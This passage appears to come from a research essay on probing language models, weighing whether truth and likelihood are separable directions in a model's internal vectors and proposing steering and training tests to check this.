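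A drop of one point is small, but these probes were not very accurate. In the five models with the strongest results, successful probes averaged about 67% on English sentences, where guessing gives 50%. The drop is also not directly comparable to the 35-point content effect, which measures a model's answers rather than what a probe can read from its vectors. Li and Kim did not steer the models, so their probes could separate grammar from plausibility even if the models' judgments confused the two.

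### Whether truth and likelihood are separable

Truth and likelihood pass the combination test for separability because the table of statements about Paris and bats has an example in every cell. But no single word is true or untrue, so truth has no direction among the output word vectors, and the causal inner product gives no prediction for the angle between truth and likelihood. Any test of that angle has to use the model's internal vectors.

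A statement's likelihood depends on the text before it, so it is easy to change likelihood while holding truth fixed, for example by asking the model to play a Victorian scientist. Changing truth while holding likelihood fixed is harder, but one could pair each true statement with a false one to which the model assigns the same probability, and fit a probe to these pairs.

Marinov and colleagues use a test in which intervening on one concept must not affect the other. Truth and likelihood probably fail it, because people try to write what is true, so correcting a false statement usually makes it more likely. Truth is one cause of likelihood, much as harmfulness is a cause of refusal. If steering a model towards treating a claim as false made it less willing to assert the claim, that would therefore not be a defect. The reverse effect would be, since a model shouldn't treat a claim as truer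 because a role or a popular myth has made the claim more likely.

Labelled data can't separate truth from current expert opinion, because that would require false statements that every expert accepts, and nobody could label those correctly. Outdated beliefs are only a partial substitute, since a modern model's training text also contains the corrections. A stronger test would be to train a model only on text written before a belief was overturned, then check whether its truth probe scores the belief as true.
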